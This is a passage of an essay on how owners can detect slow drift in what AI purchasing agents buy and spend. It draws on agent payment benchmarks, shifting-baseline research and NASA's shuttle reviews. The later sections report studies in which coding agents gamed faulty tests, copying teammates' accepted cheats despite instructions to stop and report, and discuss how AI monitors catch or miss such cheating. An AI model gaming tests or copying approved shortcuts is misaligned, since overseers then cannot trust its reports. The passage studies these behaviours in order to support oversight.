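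Some agents also make very few payment errors. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 tasks each, in which they bought information from simulated sellers with small amounts of real digital currency. Three models each passed 79 of the 80 with no payment or budget errors. An owner who uses one of those models with a clear instruction and a spending cap might reasonably expect to find nothing wrong when checking the bill.

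Human review can be affordable even when an agent makes very small payments, because the owner can check the monthly total instead of each payment. Srivastava and Paul found that the median payment in their data was $0.007 and that one human review cost 143 times as much, or about a dollar. That is too much to spend on checking a payment of less than a cent, but it is only 2 percent of a $50 order of paper.

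A more serious objection is that owners may not use the records they have. People who pay their utility bills automatically can also look up every bill, yet their consumption still creeps up. An automatic check can also fail if it compares each payment with the agent's recent history, because a patient seller can shift that history, as Srivastava and Paul note. The software would then treat a slow enough rise as normal, just as an owner with a moving baseline would.

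No published experiment seems to have given owners an agent whose spending slowly departs from their instructions and counted how many notice. The people who supervised the coding agent were looking for flaws that appeared all at once. Anthropic's data cover hundreds of sessions per user but don't record missed errors, and they come from programming, not shopping. The tests with gradually rising payments used software in place of owners. An owner who looks would probably see drift in the amount spent easily, but nobody has measured how many owners look.

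### What a spending cap can't limit

A spending cap works even if the owner never checks the bill. If the design firm's agent can't spend more than $1,100 a month, its bill reaches that amount in month 5 and stays there. The cap doesn't depend on anyone's memory, attention or idea of a normal bill, so it deals with several of the proposed causes of drift in amount.

But a cap limits only total spending, so what the agent buys can still change. A cap can even push the agent from one kind of drift into the other. Suppose the price of recycled paper goes up when the agent is already spending $1,100. It can no longer buy the same items, so it has to order less, ask the owner, or choose something cheaper. If it chooses paper with less recycled content, the monthly total stays the same. The owner sees a flat line on the spending chart and may take it as proof that the agent is under control.

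Test results suggest that keeping to a budget and buying well are separate abilities. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the 12 models together passed 94 percent of the tasks built around a tight budget, but only 66 percent of those with dishonest sellers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 budget tasks and seven of the 26 with dishonest sellers. It paid all nine times that a seller asked it to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, refused all nine times.

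In one published example, the second payment was a tenth of a cent and left the agent well within its budget of 2.4 cents, so a spending cap would not have stopped it. The company behind the test also runs the service it used to reach the models. The mistakes in the test were single ones in short tasks, which each model attempted only once, so they are not evidence of drift. But an agent that made the same small mistake every month, below the cap, would cost its owner money until someone compared the payments with the receipts.

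Automatic checks on payments have the same blind spot. The checks that caught 89 percent of gradual rises flagged only 4 percent of cases in which a seller charged the full price but delivered a cheaper version, no higher than their false alarm rate. Srivastava and Paul expected this and had included these cases as a control, because the payment is the same whichever version arrives. The checks also flagged none of the 27 cases in which the agent's money kept going to different recipients, even though payment records show who was paid.

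Even the price of a single item can be hard to judge. The checks caught just 3 percent of cases in which a genuine seller charged 15 to 70 percent too much. Honest prices in the simulation also varied, and about one in seven honest purchases cost over 15 percent more than the seller had quoted. A limit strict enough to catch the overcharging would also have blocked many of these honest purchases.

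## What makes a slow change visible again

Even with spending caps and automatic payment checks, the owner still has to find out what the agent is buying. The right remedy depends on which step of the correction has failed. A better chart could alert an owner who never opens the statements, but it wouldn't help one who has seen every change and let it pass. Gao and colleagues similarly say that remedies for misjudged changes in nature are hard to design without understanding the psychology behind the mistake, which researchers have rarely studied. Most remedies for slow drift have had little testing, and some have had none.

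### Turning a trend into a break

Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tried to make a gradual trend stand out by displaying it differently. They told nearly 800 people in the United States about a fictional town where everyone skated on the lake in winter. One group saw a chart of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw a chart showing only whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers generated the data so that the trend was equally strong in both charts.

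People then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. According to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, the average was 7.5 for the lake chart and 6.6 for the temperature chart. With real records from five northern lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. The paper reports an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time. That is a useful improvement, but many people would still react no more strongly to the lake chart.

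Liu and colleagues think the lake chart works by creating an "illusion" of a sudden shift. In a follow-up with almost 400 people, 73 percent of those who saw the lake chart thought the pattern had shifted at some point, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. The lake chart group also agreed more about when the shift happened. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo in *Study uncovers the one thing that cuts through climate apathy*, "We are not hoodwinking people." Both charts represent the same warming. But if the explanation is right, the lake chart alerts people to a real change partly by giving them a wrong idea of how it happened. An owner who saw a false break in an agent's spending in June might waste time looking for something that went wrong that month.

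The two charts also differed in subject. A lake that no longer freezes means no skating, which may upset people more than a rise in temperature does. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's paper, accepts that emotion and easier reading could both contribute. A chart that marked each winter's temperature as above or below a fixed line would test the format alone. Everyone in the experiment was shown 80 years of data, so the experiment can't show whether a yes-or-no chart would get anyone to look in the first place. The team also leaves to later research whether people who see the change go on to act.

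The design firm's owner could check each month whether the bill was over $1,100 and whether the paper came from the local mill. The first answer would change in month 6. The second would change in the month the agent switched to the national chain, and would mark a real break, because the switch happened on a particular day. Yes-or-no questions may therefore suit drift in content better than drift in amount. But they give a $1,120 month and a $1,720 month the same mark, and if the owner had set the line at $1,300, the chart would have looked reassuring for the whole first year.

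### Putting the first month beside the latest

A chart is little help if it starts after most of the change has happened. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, found an earlier starting point in old photographs. Charter boats in Key West hung each day's biggest fish on a board at the dock, and a local photographer took pictures of them. The boards had stayed the same height, so McClenachan could use them as a ruler. She measured 1,275 fish in photographs taken between 1956 and 2007, including her own from 2007.

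The average trophy fish had shrunk from 19.9 kilograms to 2.3. Most of the decline came from a change in species, as small snappers replaced large groupers. Rules against keeping the two largest groupers explain part of this, but the decline remained when McClenachan excluded protected species. The price of a trip didn't reflect any of it, so customers "paid the same amount for a less-valuable product". Spending stayed flat while what it bought changed, so a list of trips and prices would not have shown the drift.

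The photographs were useful because someone had taken them in the same way, at the same place, for decades. Nobody had meant them as a scientific baseline, and some had no date, so McClenachan had to date them by the name of the boat. An owner can deliberately create a better baseline by saving the original instruction and the first month's orders, with the product descriptions and perhaps a packet of the paper. Saving these in January takes a few minutes, but they may be impossible to recover by December.

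Old records can also be biased. Plumeridge and Roberts's *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline syndrome* compares the recent data that officials used to set conservation targets for the Dogger Bank with what fishers told government inquiries in the 19th century. In 1840 a single vessel could catch about 1.2 tonnes of halibut in a day. From 2006 to 2009 all vessels together landed an average of 2.1 tonnes a year. Some witnesses wanted the government to restrict trawling, so they had a reason to exaggerate the losses. Plumeridge and Roberts acknowledge this, but point out that fishers from different places gave similar accounts. An owner whose only record of the first paper is the seller's advertisement should be just as careful about bias.

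There is much less evidence that people decide differently once they have such a record. Thurstan (2022), in *The potential of historical ecology to aid understanding of human–ocean interactions*, writes that its effect on people's idea of a healthy sea "has yet to be quantified". Australia's snapper managers did move the start of their model after researchers reconstructed earlier catches, but this seems unusual. *Bones, shells and baselines* gives three reasons marine managers rarely use long-term data. They may not know the data exist, the data may be too patchy for their methods, or they may think the past is irrelevant when everything is changing so fast. An owner could have all these problems, for instance if the original instruction is buried in an old chat and coffee prices have risen since.

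### Judging old and new orders together

Even when comparing the latest order with the first, the owner has to decide whether the latest one is wrong. Resolving to be strict probably isn't enough, since people in Levari and colleagues' experiments changed what they counted as blue even when paid to be consistent. It should help to write a rule that leaves less to judge, such as "at least 80 percent recycled, from a mill within 50 miles". It is best to write the rule before the first order, because an owner who writes it later may word it to fit whatever the agent has been buying.

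The owner could use a blind review to check for drift that no rule covers. Someone mixes orders from the first three months with orders from the last three, removes the dates, and gives them to a reviewer along with the original instruction. After the reviewer has accepted or rejected each order, someone sorts the verdicts by date. If the reviewer rejected 10 percent of the early orders and 60 percent of the late ones, the agent's buying has drifted.

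Mixing the orders matters because the reviewer then judges them all against the same pile. In the earlier example, the owner rejected any order with an above-average departure score, but the average rose as the agent's buying got worse. In a pile with equal numbers of orders from January and December, the average would stay at 42.5, so an order with a given score would get the same verdict whichever month it came from. A lenient reviewer would be lenient toward both months' orders, so the difference between them should still show.

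Nobody seems to have tested whether blind, shuffled review reveals slow drift, in purchases or anything else. The closest example is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a study of cheating by AI agents that used blind review to measure it. A program flagged suspicious code, then AI readers judged the flagged code and a random tenth of the rest, in shuffled order and without knowing which experimental condition each piece came from. In the first experiment, 78 percent of the flags were correct, so the second review was useful. But Vaid didn't compare it with a review in date order, so we don't know whether the shuffling helped. A simple test would give the same 80 orders to two groups of reviewers, shuffled for one and sorted by date for the other, and count how many of the late orders each group rejected.

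A blind review would also be hard to keep blind. The national chain's name on an invoice reveals that the order is a late one, but without the name, the reviewer can't object to the change of seller. A reviewer who doesn't know when the agent switched sellers would be better.

### Giving the decision to someone else

People who have approved a series of exceptions have a reason to approve the next, because refusing it would suggest they were wrong to approve the earlier ones. Both inquiries into the shuttle accidents tried to give more power to people outside the shuttle program.

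After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but seventeen years later the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the office had never had that authority, and that safety staff still got their funding from the programs they checked. NASA hadn't really had independent reviewers, so the loss of Columbia doesn't show that such reviewers fail.

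The Columbia board asked for something stronger, an independent technical authority that would decide what counted as an anomaly and that alone could waive a technical requirement. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, the manager of the boosters could not have waived his own launch constraint six times in a row.

NASA set up a version of this independent authority. Soon afterwards, in 2006, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve a launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam on part of the fuel tank might come loose. Their objection went on the record, but the administrator, Michael Griffin, made the final decision. He launched anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery returned safely.

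The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, but that's weak evidence that the reforms worked. The program had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 safe flights in a row. NASA had also changed the tank and begun inspecting the tiles in orbit, which could have made the flights safer regardless of who approved them.

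At the design firm, the outsider might be a business partner or an accountant who has never approved an order. An accountant who relies on the owner for work may be in much the same position as NASA's safety staff. The outsider would also need to see the original instruction. Letting the agent's permission to spend expire on a fixed date would force a fresh decision, much as subscribers had to decide again whether to keep a service when their payment cards were replaced.

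### Tools and habits for the person supervising

Some software makes an agent's work easier to inspect. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that shows what an agent did as a timeline, with separate views for its activity, files and technical log. In a test, eight people each answered questions about two long agent sessions, one shown in AgentGUI and the other in an existing dashboard. With AgentGUI they took an average of 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and answered 93 percent correctly instead of 80 percent.

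Eight people is a very small sample, and a single score of 50 percent on the older dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. The task was also much easier than noticing drift, because the researchers asked specific questions and gave guidance on where to find the answers. An owner whose agent has slowly changed suppliers doesn't have a list of questions. The result still suggests that a good display makes checking quicker, and an owner might check more often if it took less time.

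Another approach is to train people to notice when they themselves have changed. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) is about chatbot users whose beliefs and habits shift over many conversations. It suggests a regular review, perhaps weekly, in which users look for warning signs such as asking the same question in new words or growing more confident without new information. It also proposes fixed habits, such as checking an AI's advice independently before acting on it, with more checking when more is at stake.

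Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call for experiments to test these proposals, including whether any benefit fades as people repeat the routine. Confidence was a poor guide in the earlier experiments, so a supervisor could count their checks instead. If the owner opened 20 orders in January and two in December, they are checking less, however careful they feel. But Lopez-Lopez and colleagues stress that drift isn't always harmful, and the owner may have learned which orders need a look.

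### Whether an AI monitor would do better

An AI monitor can reread the original instruction with every order, but it might still start to tolerate departures from it after seeing earlier ones approved. Vaid's experiments are relevant to this, although most of the agents were doing the work, not monitoring it.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass them all. Vaid forbade any trick to get past the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In one experiment, agents worked in teams and could see what their teammates had submitted. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

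The agents often gave the acceptance as their reason, much as NASA's managers used one approval to justify the next. The record also contained a method that worked, which seems to have mattered too. In another experiment, adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance cut cheating only from 96 percent to 68 percent.

One experiment used an AI reviewer as a monitor. It read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet when other agents saw those cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, 59 of the 172 agents cheated. An owner who rejects an improper order may therefore also need to remove it from the history the purchasing agent works from. Vaid suggests testing whether removal stops cheating from spreading.

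The reviewer's good result doesn't show whether a monitor's own standard would slip. Each cheat broke an explicit rule all at once, and Vaid didn't test a reviewer that had already read a long series of approved departures. Until someone does, it seems safer to show a monitor the instruction and the order without the earlier approvals. The record an agent inherits does appear to matter. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In Menon and colleagues' tests, models given a drifting agent's full record often continued in the wrong direction.

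But a monitor can't detect a trend without history, so it would also need the first month's orders for comparison. AgentGUI's automated manager works partly this way. It breaks the original task into criteria, looks for evidence in the agent's files, and sends the agent back if something is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested it on agents that had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient's records. One audit raised the completion rate from 44 to 78 percent for one small model and from 92 to 98 percent for the largest. But the scoring was based only on whether the files existed, so a purchasing agent that always delivered some kind of paper would have passed.

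The choice of model could matter a great deal. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid also cites other researchers' finding that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so models from the same company can behave differently. AI monitors may also make errors that people don't. For example, the simple model shifted its categories in the opposite direction from humans. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and none of the cheating grew gradually.

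### When to move the baseline

A fixed baseline also raises an alarm when the owner's wishes have changed. If the firm hires two more designers, it will need more coffee, and every bill will look too high until somebody resets the baseline. People who keep getting alarms they know are false will probably start to ignore the real ones too.

Conservation researchers have the same problem because ecosystems change even if nobody intervenes. *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* therefore warns that a fixed starting point may be a poor way to judge a project. The alternative is to compare the result with what would have happened without the project. By that measure, a project that only slowed a decline might count as a success. An owner can do something similar by pricing January's basket again in December. If the same goods from the same sellers would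 now cost $1,090, then $90 of the $240 rise comes from higher prices and the other $150 from the agent's choices.

No date is obviously the right baseline. *Reference state and benchmark concepts for better biodiversity conservation in contemporary ecosystems* describes one global assessment that measured ecosystem decline against prehistory, while a well-known index of animal populations starts in 1970. Alagona, Sandlos and Wiersma (2012), in *Past Imperfect*, add that conditions keep changing, so no past state can serve as an exact template for restoration. An AI agent's owner can at least compare its spending with the original instruction, though they may have written that instruction in a hurry.

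Resetting the baseline can hide the drift again. In the earlier example of a $20 monthly rise and a $100 alarm, the owner might look at the bill each time the alarm sounds, find nothing shocking, and make that bill the new baseline.

| Month of alarm | Bill | Baseline in force | Rise the owner sees | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1,120 | $1,000 | $120 | $120 |
| 12 | $1,240 | $1,120 | $120 | $240 |
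| 18 | $1,360 | $1,240 | $120 | $360 |
| 24 | $1,480 | $1,360 | $120 | $480 |
| 30 | $1,600 | $1,480 | $120 | $600 |
| 36 | $1,720 | $1,600 | $120 | $720 |

The alarm works every time, but after three years the bill is the same as it would have been without one. The owner has considered six separate rises of $120 but never the total rise of $720.

A more careful owner would raise the baseline only by the amount the reason justifies. If January's basket now costs $1,090, that becomes the baseline, and December's bill of $1,240 still sets off the alarm. The owner could also keep the original figure and add a second alarm, set $300 above it, that nobody resets. It would sound in month 16, when the bill reaches $1,320, and the owner would have to consider the whole rise. These safeguards follow from the arithmetic, but there don't seem to be any trials of how owners would use them.

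For the contents of the basket, the equivalent is a list of every substitution the owner has approved, with the reason for each, kept beside the original instruction. Someone other than the owner could read the list once a year. The hardest case is an owner whose wishes have changed because of the drift itself. An owner who now prefers the chain's coffee can reasonably keep buying it, but should probably try one more bag of the original before deciding.
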